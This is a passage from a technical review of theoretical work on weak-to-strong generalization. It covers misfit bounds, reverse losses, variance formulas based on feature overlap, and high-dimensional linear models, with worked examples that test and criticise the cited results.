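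average student error = average supervisor error − average misfit + E[(f − s)(ψ′(ḡ) − ψ′(s))]

The identity does not require convexity because its derivation does not depend on how the student was trained. It holds even for an untrained student. As with squared loss, a guaranteed gain instead requires the student to be close to the posterior mean teacher.

Otherwise the bound can again be too loose to guarantee anything, because it uses the absolute value of the last term. In the example with a truth of 0.9, ḡ is 0.6 and the last term is −0.088, which favors the student. The bound replaces it with +0.088, which is four times the misfit.

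The identity alone doesn't explain why a student would end up near the posterior mean teacher. Xu and colleagues prove that larger students get closer to it, but only for the squared-loss example from the previous section. They conjecture that the same happens with KL, but nobody has a formal theory of how test error changes with model size under cross-entropy.

They also tested the idea on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen models that classified Amazon reviews. To approximate the posterior mean teacher, they fine-tuned several copies of the supervisor on separate portions of the data and combined the copies' predictions. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students trained on one supervisor's labels, and the difference was smaller for larger students. The theory predicts this if larger students approach the posterior mean teacher unaided. But combined labels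 are also more accurate, and larger students might be less sensitive to label quality, so these results don't establish their explanation.

### Do reverse losses work better?

Yao and colleagues argue that reverse KL should also help in practice. Forward KL heavily penalizes a student for giving little probability to an answer that the supervisor assigns substantial probability, so the student has to cover all of the supervisor's guesses. Reverse KL penalizes the student for giving probability to answers that the supervisor rates very unlikely, so the student can concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions. A weak supervisor's low-probability guesses are probably mostly noise, so ignoring them should help.

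With only two classes, there are no minor guesses to ignore, so the two orders of KL differ only in how much weight they give each label. In the table above, reverse KL pulls the student toward 0.1, the supervisor's more confident answer. This helps when the truth is 0.1 and hurts when it is 0.5, so neither order is better in general. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify errors when the supervision is very noisy.

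Yao and colleagues compared the losses on two datasets of paired chatbot responses, in which the model predicts which response people preferred for its harmlessness or helpfulness. Among GPT-2 models, reverse KL produced a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 comparisons. Among Pythia models, another family of small language models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12, little better than chance. They suggest that the Pythia supervisors were less noisy, which left less for a reverse loss to correct.

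Both teams also studied reverse cross-entropy, which behaves very differently from reverse KL. It equals KL(s‖g) plus the student's entropy, so minimizing it favors confident predictions. Consider again the student that can output anything from 0.7 to 0.95, with a supervisor at 0.6. Minimizing reverse KL gives 0.7, but minimizing reverse cross-entropy gives 0.95. If the truth is 0.9, this is a large improvement, with an error of 0.021. But the student's error is 0.324 if the truth is 0.7, compared with 0.022 for the supervisor.

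The misfit theorem therefore doesn't extend to reverse cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues do state a bound for it:

CE(f, s) ≤ ½(CE(f, g) − KL(s‖g)) + log c

The paper calls log c negligible for two classes, but log 2 is the cross-entropy of a model that predicts 50–50 on every input. The bound also fails in the case just described, where the true value is 0.7, because the left side (0.935) exceeds the right side (0.843).

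Xu and colleagues' inequality for cross-entropy gives no separate reason to prefer confident students, although they infer from it that a more confident student is more likely to beat its supervisor. They infer this because the student's entropy appears in the inequality as a penalty. But the reverse cross-entropy term contains the same entropy with the opposite sign, so the two cancel, leaving only the KL misfit.

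Overconfidence matters less if accuracy is the only goal, and reverse cross-entropy has an advantage in that case. For two classes, Xu and colleagues prove that moving hard labels toward 50–50, say from 0 and 1 to 0.49 and 0.51, doesn't change which student minimizes the reverse cross-entropy loss. In their experiments, students trained with this loss stayed accurate even when the labels were within a tenth of a percentage point of 50–50, while students trained with ordinary cross-entropy rapidly lost accuracy.

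With the supervisors' original labels, the results depended on the task. Xu and colleagues tested six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models on each of two preference datasets. On the harder dataset, with accuracies between 66% and 71%, reverse cross-entropy beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs. On the easier one, with accuracies between 92% and 97%, it did so for only one pair. This supports the idea that a reverse loss helps when the supervisor is unsure. In all 12 cases, a loss that combined reverse and ordinary cross-entropy achieved the best result or tied for it. One such loss uses reverse cross-entropy on labels the supervisor has low confidence in and ordinary cross-entropy on the rest.

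### Limits on the gain, and calibration

The results so far give a minimum for the student's gain over its supervisor, and *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a maximum. The student's error differs from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of the misfit. This holds for any student, without assuming convexity or realizability. A student that copies its supervisor closely therefore can't do much better or much worse. Yao, Yang and colleagues see a paradox in this, because training minimizes the disagreement that a gain requires.

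These bounds are too loose to be useful as numerical limits. The constant depends on the smallest probability a model can output, which was 0.001 in the experiments of the *Revisiting* paper. With that value, even the paper's improved constant is about 1,400. Since the error of such a model can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9, the bound limits the gain only when the misfit is below about 0.00002.

Yao and colleagues also study how weak training affects calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. They state that with two classes, the calibration errors of the student and the supervisor differ by at most √(1 − e^(−misfit)).

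The stated limit can't hold for the paper's definition of calibration error, which groups inputs by the exact probability the model gives them. Suppose the answer is "yes" for A and "no" for B, and the supervisor gives 0.5 for both. The supervisor is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs it rates at 0.5 are "yes". If the student gives 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, every input it rates at 0.51 is "yes" and every input it rates at 0.49 is "no", so its calibration error is 0.49. The misfit is only 0.0002, and the stated limit is 0.014. The student also gets both answers right, so it is much more accurate than the supervisor despite its worse calibration.

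Their experiments are more informative. When they trained GPT-2 and Pythia students on weak labels for more epochs, or passes through the data, the students' accuracy fell and their calibration improved, both moving toward the supervisor's values. The largest GPT-2 student eventually fell below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. Perfect imitation would have lowered the student's accuracy only to that figure. The rest of the drop may come from overfitting, since the student had only 4,000 weak labels.

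## Finite-sample results on feature overlap and intrinsic dimension

The misfit theorems take the student's failure to copy its supervisor as given. Two papers from February 2025 instead use the two models' features and the amount of data to predict how much of the supervisor's error the student will pick up. Dong and colleagues study errors that come from noise in the true labels, while Xue and colleagues study errors that come from features the supervisor lacks. Their results seem at first to favor opposite choices of supervisor.

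### Why a supervisor with good features still makes mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that students also beat their supervisors on fairly easy tasks, where the supervisor's features seem good enough. Dong and colleagues start from this observation. If both models can represent the right answer, it isn't obvious why the student does better.

They attribute this to the supervisor learning from a limited number of noisy labels. Each of its n training labels is the true value plus random noise with variance σ². The head fits some of this noise, so a different set of n labels would have led to different mistakes. The supervisor's variance is the part of its average squared error that this noise causes. Its bias is the rest, which would remain even if the labels had no noise.

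The theory considers linear heads trained on frozen features with squared loss and no regularization. The student trains on N weakly labeled inputs. The best possible head on the supervisor's features has error ρ_w, and the best possible head on the student's features has error ρ_s. Dong and colleagues assume that both are much smaller than σ², so that variance makes up most of the error.

### Intrinsic dimension and overlap

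The intrinsic dimension of a model is the number of feature directions it effectively uses for the task. If a model outputs 2,000 features that are all combinations of the same 200, its intrinsic dimension is 200. Dong and colleagues write d_s for the student's intrinsic dimension and d_w for the supervisor's. They cite earlier evidence that better pretrained models tend to have lower intrinsic dimensions, so they expect d_s to be smaller than d_w in practice.

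The correlation dimension, d_sw, measures how much the two sets of features overlap. It is the sum of the squared correlations between every student feature and every supervisor feature, after each model's features have been converted into uncorrelated features with a mean square of 1. If the models share exactly 10 directions and are otherwise uncorrelated, d_sw is 10. Partial similarity also counts, so two single-feature models whose features have a correlation of 0.5 have a d_sw of 0.25. The correlation dimension can't exceed the smaller of the two models' intrinsic dimensions.

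### The variance formulas

For Gaussian features, the variances have exact formulas:

supervisor variance = σ² × d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student variance = σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_sw + (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)]

In the supervisor's formula, each of the d_w directions picks up noise with variance σ²/(n − d_w − 1). This is roughly σ²/n when there are many more labels than directions, but very large when there are barely more, because the head then fits almost all of the noise.

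The brackets in the student's formula contain two contributions. One comes from the d_sw shared directions, where the student copies the supervisor's noise in full because it can express those directions. More weak labels don't help, because the supervisor makes the same mistake in every label and the student only learns to copy it more accurately.

The supervisor's other directions, effectively d_w − d_sw of them, are unrelated to the student's features, so errors in these directions act like independent random noise for the student. Across N inputs, this noise is a vector of N random numbers, while the student's head can only produce vectors in a d_s-dimensional subspace. On average, a fraction d_s/N of the noise's squared norm lies in that subspace. The student fits that fraction and filters out the rest.

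With unlimited weak labels, the chance fit disappears and the student retains a fraction d_sw/d_w of the supervisor's variance. This is the split between inside and outside error from the squared-loss section, but we can now predict both parts before training the student.

The Gaussian assumption matters because uncorrelated Gaussian features are also independent, so the errors in unshared directions are random with respect to the student's features. For a wider class of distributions, Dong and colleagues give an upper bound of the same form with unspecified constants.

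### A worked example

Suppose the noise variance is 0.01, the student's intrinsic dimension is 100 and the supervisor's is 200. The supervisor trains on 401 true labels and the student on 2,000 weak ones. Then n − d_w − 1 is 200, so the supervisor's variance is 0.01 × 200/200 = 0.0100. The student's variance depends on the overlap:

| Overlap | Noise copied in shared directions | Noise fitted by chance | Student variance | PGR, counting variance only |
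|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00050 | 0.00048 | 0.00098 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.00250 | 0.00038 | 0.0029 | 0.74 |
| 90 | 0.00450 | 0.00028 | 0.0048 | 0.55 |

The student has a lower variance than its supervisor in every row. But anyone with 401 true labels could also train the student on them directly, which would give a variance of σ²d_s/(n − d_s − 1) = 0.01 × 100/300 = 0.0033. Training on weak labels gives a lower variance than this at an overlap of 10 but not at 90, with break-even at about 60. Training the student on all 2,401 inputs with true labels would give 0.0004, which is the ceiling used for the PGR column.

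The formula gives the student's error against the true values, but only on the N inputs it trained on. On new inputs, the student picks up a d_s/(N − d_s − 1) share of the random noise instead of d_s/N. With 2,000 weak labels the difference is negligible, since the student's variance at an overlap of 10 rises only from 0.00098 to 0.0010. The difference is much larger when there are few weak labels. Dong and colleagues conclude that the student generally has the lower variance once N exceeds d_s, but on new inputs that guarantee requires N to be more than about twice d_s. At N = 110, the student would amplify the noise in unshared directions elevenfold.

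Dong and colleagues tested their formulas in simulations with the same noise level and intrinsic dimensions, and the measured errors followed the predictions. At an overlap of 10, the student beat both its supervisor and the directly trained student, given a moderate number of true labels and enough weak ones. At an overlap of 90, it beat only the supervisor. When they cut the noise variance to 0.0004, about equal to ρ_s + ρ_w, the student could fail to beat even the supervisor.

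These simulations are good evidence for the formulas but a poor test of the assumption that both models have adequate features. The target's mean square averages only about 0.0003. At an overlap of 10, the supervisor's features miss roughly four-fifths of the target, which still satisfies the assumption because the missing part is small compared with the noise. But in the worked example, a model that always predicted zero would do better than the student.

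### Why the relative gain can fall with more true labels

Let q = n − d_w − 1, which is 200 in the example. Once bias is included, Dong and colleagues prove that

PGR ≥ 1 − d_sw/d_w − (d_s/N)(d_w − d_sw)/d_w − (q/d_w)(ρ_s/σ²) − ((q + d_w)/d_w)(ρ_w/σ²)

The two terms after the 1 are the copied noise and the noise fitted by chance, each as a share of the supervisor's variance. The last two terms, which grow with q, account for what the models' features miss.

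More true labels shrink the supervisor's variance, which is the part of its error that the student can remove. The part that comes from inadequate features doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose ρ_s and ρ_w are both 0.0001, or 1% of the noise variance, with an overlap of 10 and 2,000 weak labels. The bound guarantees a PGR of 0.87 with 401 true labels, but only 0.49 with 4,201. The student's error may well be lower with 4,201 labels, but the supervisor's is lower too, and variance makes up a smaller share of it.

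A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the PGR itself falls, but it did fall in the simulations.

Whether the weakly trained student outperforms direct training depends on n, the number of true labels. If n is barely above d_w, the supervisor is so noisy that its student does worse. With 211 true labels and an overlap of 10, the student's variance is 0.0195, against 0.0091 for direct training. Weak training does better with a few hundred labels, but direct training does better again with very many, because the weakly trained student inherits errors from the supervisor's inadequate features. Dong and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in some language tasks.

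Real features rarely divide cleanly into directions a model uses and directions it doesn't. For features whose strength declines gradually across directions, Dong and colleagues prove a bound for ridge regression. The bound replaces the overlap with a version that weights each direction by its strength in both models. As before, no number of weak labels can remove the noise in the shared directions.

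### When a different supervisor is a worse one

Under the formulas, the best supervisor seems to be the one whose features differ most from the student's, but only if both sets of features suffice for the task.

If both models can express the target exactly, they share at least one direction, the target itself, so the overlap is at least 1. In the earlier example, the two models recognize cars from different evidence, the logo or the design, but still have the correct answer in common. An overlap of 1 out of 200 would be ideal and would give a student variance of 0.00055.

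Dong and colleagues also consider an overlap of zero. They find that the PGR approaches 1 as N grows, provided the noise is large enough to make ρ_s and ρ_w negligible. But with no overlap, ρ_s + ρ_w is at least as large as the mean square of the target, so the target must also be negligible compared with the noise. The PGR would then be close to 1 even though the student learned almost nothing from the supervisor except how to avoid its noise.

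The supervisor's bias is ρ_w × (1 + d_w/(n − d_w − 1)), and Dong and colleagues show only that the student's bias is at most this amount plus ρ_s. Their bound doesn't determine how much of the supervisor's bias the student removes. They list this as a limitation.

### Features the supervisor lacks

Xue and colleagues address this gap by asking how far the student falls short of the same student trained on true labels for the same inputs. They call the average squared difference between the two students' predictions the prediction gap.

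The analysis divides each model's representation into a principal part and a remainder. In the principal part, the training data accurately reflect the whole population, so patterns the model learns there carry over to new inputs. The remainder must either be very small or spread so evenly over many dimensions that all training inputs look about equally unrelated to one another. The model may use the remainder to memorize training labels, but this has almost no effect on its predictions for new inputs.

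The theory describes each principal part by a kernel matrix. This is an N × N table whose entries are the inner products between the principal features of each pair of the student's training inputs, a measure of how similar the model considers them. Let K be this table divided by N. Then define

P = K(K + cI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and c is the effective amount of regularization, some of it chosen by the researcher and some supplied by the remainder.

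The matrix P acts as a filter on patterns of labels across the N inputs. It multiplies a pattern that has strength λ in K by λ/(λ + c). If c is 0.01, a pattern with strength 1 passes almost unchanged, at 99%, while a pattern with strength 0.001 shrinks to 9%. So P keeps what the model can readily learn and suppresses the rest. With P_w for the supervisor, P_s for the student and y for the list of true labels, the main theorem is

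prediction gap ≈ ‖P_s(I − P_w)y‖² / N

In P_s(I − P_w), the factor I − P_w is applied to the true labels first and leaves the part that the supervisor can't learn, which is its error. P_s then keeps only the part of that error that the student can express. The result is what the student could have learned from the true labels but can't learn from the supervisor. The approximation error vanishes as the amount of data grows, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

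If regularization is light and the student's principal features have comparable strengths, the student's total error is approximately the prediction gap plus the error it would have if trained on true labels. This has the same form as the identity for linear subspaces in the squared-loss section. This result adds a formula for the supervisor's error based on its own features.

The theorem needs the true labels y, but it also implies a bound that doesn't:

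prediction gap ≤ C × ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖², up to a vanishing error

Here C is the labels' mean square, and the norm is the largest factor by which the operator can multiply any pattern of labels, so the bound covers the worst possible task. If the student has even one strong feature that is unrelated to all of the supervisor's, the norm is close to 1 and the bound on the gap is close to C. The bound is then nearly useless as an estimate of the error, but the norm might still rank supervisors correctly. Xue and colleagues use it to rank supervisors in experiments that include 52 language models.

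### Overfitting that does no harm

According to this theory, a student can fit its weak labels almost perfectly and still beat its supervisor. This is benign overfitting, in which a model fits errors in its training data without repeating them on new inputs. Xue and colleagues give three general conditions for it: the student's remainder can fit any labels, training on true labels gives a nearly perfect student, and the prediction gap is smaller than the supervisor's error.

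In this example, the target y is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has one strong feature, equal to y. The supervisor's strong feature is 0.77y + 0.63ζ, where ζ is an irrelevant random number, also with variance 1. Both models also have a huge number of faint, random features.

Because its strong feature is unreliable, the supervisor minimizes its mean squared error by shrinking its predictions toward zero. After training, it outputs about 0.6y + 0.49ζ. Its error is −0.4y + 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

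The student learns 0.6y from its strong feature. The rest of the weak label, 0.49ζ, is unrelated to y. The student fits this part too, using the faint features, because each training input has a nearly unique combination of them. A new input has a different combination, so the memorized values contribute almost nothing. On new inputs, the student outputs about 0.6y, and its error is 0.16.

The student has therefore corrected the part of the error that involves ζ but kept the −0.4y, because its strong feature can express that term. More weak labels wouldn't remove this error, since they all understate y in the same way. The error hardly matters if the task is only to predict whether y is positive, which the supervisor gets right about 78% of the time and the student almost always.

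This example also shows why the misfit has to be measured on new inputs. The student matches the weak labels almost exactly on its training data, which suggests zero misfit and no gain. On new inputs, its predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.49ζ, and the misfit is 0.24, which equals the gain.

### Noise and missing features in one formula

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the two theories side by side, one concerned with variance and the other with features that the supervisor has not learned. The Gaussian model of Dong and colleagues is simple enough to contain both effects. Let m be the mean square of the part of the supervisor's missing target that the student can express. With unlimited weak labels, the student's error is

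(σ² + ρ_w) × d_sw/(n − d_w − 1) + m + ρ_s

This follows from applying the student's projection to the supervisor's full error, not just to the part caused by label noise. The first term is the noise the student copies in the shared directions. It contains ρ_w as well as σ² because any part of the target that the supervisor's features can't express acts like extra label noise while the supervisor trains. m is Xue and colleagues' prediction gap for a lightly regularized supervisor with unlimited data, and ρ_s is what the student could not have learned from any labels.

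Each theory largely leaves out the other's main term. Dong and colleagues assume that m is small. Xue and colleagues assume enough data for sample averages to match population averages, which makes the noise term vanish. Their theory therefore doesn't cover the worked example above, where the supervisor has only about two labels per direction.

The formula also explains the apparently conflicting advice. A supervisor with different features reduces the copied noise, but if the differences include features that the task requires, m increases. Suppose the target has a mean square of 1 and depends equally on all 100 of the student's features. The supervisor has either 10 or 90 of these features, and the rest of its 200 are irrelevant. With 401 true labels, a noise variance of 0.01 and unlimited weak labels, the results are:

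| Overlap | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 90 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The supervisor with less overlap produces the larger gain and the higher PGR, but its student is far worse. Most of that gain comes from correcting mistakes that the other supervisor never made. So even if dissimilar supervisors lead to larger gains, they don't necessarily lead to better students, and researchers need to report the student's error as well.

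*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the distinction between noise and missing features but changes the training method. It studies linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. The student again copies the supervisor's noise in the directions it has learned and dampens it elsewhere, but here the set of learned directions grows with training because the student learns its strongest features first. Overlap therefore depends on how long the student trains as well as on the two representations.

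*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) likewise treats variance reduction and bias reduction as separate mechanisms. If variance dominates the supervisor's error, a suitable student's error can always fall faster than the supervisor's as the data grow. Otherwise, this is possible only under further conditions.

The two mechanisms also favor different students. To filter out noise, a student should have few features beyond those the task needs, so Dong and colleagues associate strength with a low intrinsic dimension. They note that when the main problem is a target the weaker model can't express, the student usually needs a higher intrinsic dimension.

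## High-dimensional linear models of regression and classification

Dong and colleagues assumed that the models' features miss little of the target, and Xue and colleagues assumed plenty of data. Analyses of high-dimensional linear models make neither assumption, though they do assume very simple features, usually Gaussian. They keep the linear heads but let the number of features be comparable to the number of labels or far larger, so the weak and strong models can both make large errors even when the target is linear.

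Three papers use high-dimensional linear models for different purposes. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, work out which labels are best for a given student. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a classifier that learns from almost random labels. Moniri and Hassani, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study students that correct a badly regularized supervisor or have better prior knowledge. The table covers their linear models.

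| | Ildiz and colleagues | Wu and Sahai | Moniri and Hassani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Gaussian, with any variances | Gaussian, with two levels of variance; the supervisor has a subset of the student's features | Gaussian, all with the same variance |
| Noise | In the true labels and the weak labels | None in the true labels | In the true labels |
| Training | Minimum-norm interpolation | Minimum-norm interpolation of yes-or-no labels | Ridge regression |
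| Source of the gain | Feature selection | Averaging of noise, helped by the student's feature variances | Regularization |

### Predictable errors from random data

In a high-dimensional analysis, the number of features d and the number of labels n grow together. Each dataset is random, but the error sums contributions from so many directions that it converges to a computable value. Suppose a linear model has a quarter as many features as labels, and the label noise has variance 1. Ordinary least squares then has an error of about 1/3, whether there are 500 features and 2,000 labels or ten times as many of each. If d stayed fixed while n grew, the error would go to zero.

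The penalty in ridge regression is λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ reduces the noise that the weights pick up but also shrinks the signal.

With more features than labels, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels exactly. Minimum-norm interpolation picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. This solution is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty λ goes to zero, and gradient descent on the squared loss also converges to it if the weights start at zero.

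### Correcting too little regularization

In Moniri and Hassani's simplest model, the supervisor and student both use ridge regression on the same features. The student is "strong" only because it has a better penalty.

In an example with 500 features, 2,000 true labels, noise variance 1 and a target with mean square 1, a supervisor trained with no penalty learns the true weights plus noise, and its error is 0.333. All features have the same variance, so a student with penalty λ and unlimited weak labels learns the supervisor's weights multiplied by 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1/3, this factor is 3/4. Losing a quarter of the target adds 1/16 to the student's error, but the error from the supervisor's noise falls to 9/16 of its original value. The student's total error is 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.25.

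The supervisor could have made this correction itself by using the best penalty, which is the noise variance times d/n, or 0.25 here. Its error would then be 0.236, and no ridge student could improve on it, because its weights would already have the best possible length. If the supervisor's penalty is above the best value, its weights are too short, and a ridge student can only shorten them further. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student gains only if the supervisor's penalty is below the best value.

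That is sufficient if the student has more weak labels than features and a light enough penalty. With fewer labels than features, the student recovers only part of the supervisor's weights, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of shrinking them. One of their simulations has 416 weak labels for 500 features, and the supervisor's best penalty is 1. By their exact error formula, the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is below about 0.33. Their Theorem 5 gives a different condition for this case, but it can't be right, because it rules out any gain when the supervisor has no penalty, whereas the formula gives a gain there.

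### Prior knowledge in the penalty

A student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if the student's penalty suits the task. In their second model, Moniri and Hassani suppose that pretraining has given the student a direction in feature space that correlates with the target. The penalty barely applies along that direction but is unchanged in the others. This is equivalent to training the output layer of a two-layer linear network whose first layer amplifies the pretrained direction, so it is a simple model of a better representation.

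With the same 500 features and 2,000 true labels, a well-tuned supervisor has an error of 0.236. The table gives the error of a student with unlimited weak labels and the best penalty.

| Correlation of the pretrained direction with the target | Student error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.68 | 0.222 |
| 0.89 | 0.168 |
| 0.98 | 0.089 |

The large gains require a student whose pretrained direction is already close to the target. At a correlation of 0.98, the right multiple of that direction would have an error of only 0.04 by itself, so the weak labels need to supply little more than the multiple's sign and size. The size they supply is too small because the supervisor's penalty makes it underestimate the target by about a quarter, and the student reproduces this error along the pretrained direction.

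### The best labels for a given student

Ildiz and colleagues allow features with different variances. Their student has more features than labels and fits n labels from a linear supervisor by minimum-norm interpolation. They first treat the supervisor's weights as given and show that the weights that lead to the most accurate student are usually not the true weights.

Although interpolation has no explicit penalty, the student learns only a share k of each feature's contribution to the labels:

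k = v/(v + τ)

Here v is the feature's variance, and τ is the value that makes the shares of all features add up to n. Shares range from near 0 for low-variance features to near 1 for high-variance ones.

Suppose the supervisor's weight on a feature is r times the true weight. Relative to the feature's contribution to the target's mean square, the student's error from that feature is

(1 − kr)² + [Ω/(1 − Ω)] × (1 − k)² r²

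where Ω is the sum of all the squared shares divided by n. The first term is the error from learning the wrong amount of the feature. The second is a side effect. Because the student must fit every label exactly, it explains what it hasn't learned about this feature with accidental combinations of other features, which are useless on new inputs. Noise in the labels adds a separate term that does not depend on the supervisor's weights.

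The error is smallest at

r = k / (k² + [Ω/(1 − Ω)] × (1 − k)²)

This is above 1 if k is above Ω and below 1 otherwise. The best supervisor therefore exaggerates features the student learns well, to offset the student's shrinkage, and understates those the student learns badly.

Suppose a student has 100 labels, 100 strong features with variance 36 and 200 weak features with variance 1. Then τ is 9, and the student learns 80% of each strong feature and 10% of each weak one. Ω is 0.66. The best supervisor multiplies the true weights by 1.11 on the strong features and by 0.06 on the weak ones.

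A simpler supervisor drops some features and uses the true weights on the rest. If the labels include a weak feature at its true weight, the student's error from it is 2.38 times the feature's contribution to the target. Dropping the feature costs only 1 times that contribution. In general, dropping a feature helps if (1 − k)² exceeds 1 − Ω. If the strong features account for 90% of the target's mean square and there is no noise, the errors are:

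| Labels | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 | 0.344 |
| Weak features dropped | 0.100 | 0.206 |
| Best linear supervisor | 0.100 | 0.197 |

So a student with little data can do better when trained on weak labels than on the same number of true labels. But the student in the second row still does worse than its supervisor. Whenever a supervisor only drops features, the student's error equals the supervisor's error plus a nonnegative term, so the result doesn't explain how a student can outperform its supervisor.

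The best supervisor for a student can be less accurate than the student, but only if it exaggerates the true weights to an extreme degree. Suppose the student has 1,000 labels, learns half the weight on each of 10 useful features, and also has a million useless features with tiny variances. The best supervisor nearly doubles the true weights, so its error is 99% of the target's mean square. The student halves those weights, and its error is about 0.3%, compared with 25% if it had trained on true labels. A real supervisor seems unlikely to make errors that offset the student's halving so well.

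True labels are optimal if all features have the same variance or if labels outnumber features. The gain therefore comes entirely from offsetting the uneven shrinkage of an interpolating student.

Ildiz and colleagues also derive the error when the supervisor itself interpolates a finite set of noisy labels, and simulations with 100 features match the formula. The formal guarantees are much weaker. They bound the probability that the error differs from its predicted value by more than ε, but the bound depends on dε⁴, which is d/10,000 for ε = 0.1. The guarantee is therefore probably uninformative unless d is well above 10,000.

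### A lower error with the same exponent

A scaling law describes how the error falls as the number of training examples, n, increases, and its exponent sets the rate. Ildiz and colleagues study features whose variances fall as i^(−a), where i is the feature's rank, and whose contributions to the target fall as i^(−b). When the student trains on true labels, its error falls as n^(−(b−1)) or n^(−2a), whichever is slower, provided the label noise shrinks at least as fast. Training on labels from the best supervisor gives the same exponent.

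For a = 2, b = 1.5 and no noise, the error falls as 1/√n. According to the formulas for a very large number of features, the best supervisor lowers the student's error by about 38% for any large n, the same reduction as having 2.6 times as many true labels. With a better exponent, this advantage would grow without limit as n increases.

The exponent can't improve here because a student with n labels learns little about features ranked far beyond n, whatever the labels are. These features' share of the target also falls as 1/√n. In this case, a supervisor that drops features should keep roughly the first n, so the ideal supervisor uses fewer features when there is less data.

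This limit applies to a comparison with true labels, so it doesn't conflict with the finding in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student's error can fall faster than its supervisor's.

Ildiz and colleagues also tested images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image model, on labels from three small networks of 28,000 to 127,000 parameters. The students beat their supervisors every time but never beat a ResNet-50 trained on true labels. This is the reverse of the pattern for a supervisor that drops features. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that the small networks don't select features the way the theory requires, a plausible but untested explanation. The supervisors also labeled their own training images, which may have made the labels unusually accurate.

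### Learning from almost random labels

As the problem grows, the accuracy of Wu and Sahai's student approaches 100%, while its supervisor's approaches 50%. The student outperforms the supervisor even though it fits every weak label in its training set and could copy the supervisor exactly, since its features include all of the supervisor's.

The true label is the sign of a single feature. The student has a few favored features with high variance, including this one, and very many features with low variance. Its representation is strong only because it favors the feature that determines the label, which the supervisor's representation favors less.

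Suppose the supervisor's score has a correlation of 0.1 with the true feature, so its accuracy is 53%. The rest of its score is a fixed but meaningless combination of low-variance features. The student has a billion low-variance features and 10 favored features, each with 10,000 times the variance of a low-variance one.

With so many features, the training inputs are almost at right angles to one another, so interpolation amounts to multiplying each input by its label, +1 or −1, and adding up the results. In this sum, a feature's influence is proportional to its variance times its correlation with the labels. The true feature's correlation is a tenth of the meaningless combination's, but its variance is 10,000 times as large, so its influence is 1,000 times as large. The student therefore filters out almost all of the supervisor's systematic error.

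Irrelevant features still correlate slightly with the labels by chance, because the number of inputs is finite. The true feature's total grows in proportion to the number of weak labels m, while the irrelevant features' totals grow only as √m. By this approximation, the student's accuracy is around 67% with 1,000 weak labels and 84% with 10,000.

Wu and Sahai call the true feature's part of the student's score its survival and everything else its contamination. The student's accuracy is

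1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(survival/contamination)

Classification tolerates a weaker signal than regression because only the ratio of signal to contamination matters. The student's score may contain a tiny fraction of the correct signal, but its sign is still right if the contamination is smaller. In regression, a score that small would be almost entirely wrong. The supervisor does need some real signal, because if its accuracy is within about 1/√m of 50%, the student can't distinguish its labels from random guesses.

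### The two phases

The formal result expresses every quantity as a power of n, the number of true labels. The student has n^p features, of which n^r are favored. Each favored feature has a variance of about n^(p−q−r), compared with about 1 for the rest, so a larger q means less favoring. The supervisor has its own exponents p′, q′ and r′, and its accuracy approaches 50% if p′ + 1 < 2(q′ + r′).

The student trains on n^u weak labels, with u above 1. According to Wu and Sahai, its accuracy approaches 100% if

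u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and 50% if u is below this value. The two terms in the minimum correspond to accidental correlations with the other favored features and with the low-variance features. The theorem also requires q + r > u and q′ + r′ > 1, and sets an upper limit on u that they consider a technical necessity.

For example, suppose a student has p = 3, q = 1 and r = 0.3, and its supervisor has p′ = 2.4, q′ = 1.5 and r′ = 0.3. The supervisor is at chance because 3.4 is less than 3.6. The stated threshold is 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, so n^1.2 weak labels should be enough, but n^1.05 should not.

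The exact threshold is doubtful. With p = 3, q = 0.4 and r = 0.9 for the student and p′ = 2.9, q′ = 0.9 and r′ = 0.8 for the supervisor, the supervisor's accuracy approaches 100%. Yet under the stated condition, a student trained on n^1.2 of these nearly perfect labels would perform at chance, although the same number of true labels would make it nearly perfect. The error seems to come from the proof's use of raw weights to measure the supervisor's alignment with the truth, when the supervisor's labels depend on the weights multiplied by the size of each feature. Correcting this doesn't change the mechanism, but it lowers the threshold, so the student needs fewer weak labels than stated.

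The sharp jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy also depends on the true label following a single feature direction. If the label follows several, Wu and Sahai expect a transition between two intermediate levels of accuracy. In their simulations, with 50 true labels and up to about 160 weak ones, accuracy rose gradually. At this scale, averaging the inputs in each class worked considerably better than interpolation. Wu and Sahai compare averaging to the first few steps of gradient descent.

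The student is expected to imitate its supervisor once weak labels far outnumber features. Imitation could begin with fewer labels if the student's features moderately favor the supervisor's errors, but a model with only two levels of variance can't represent that case.

### Easy and hard features

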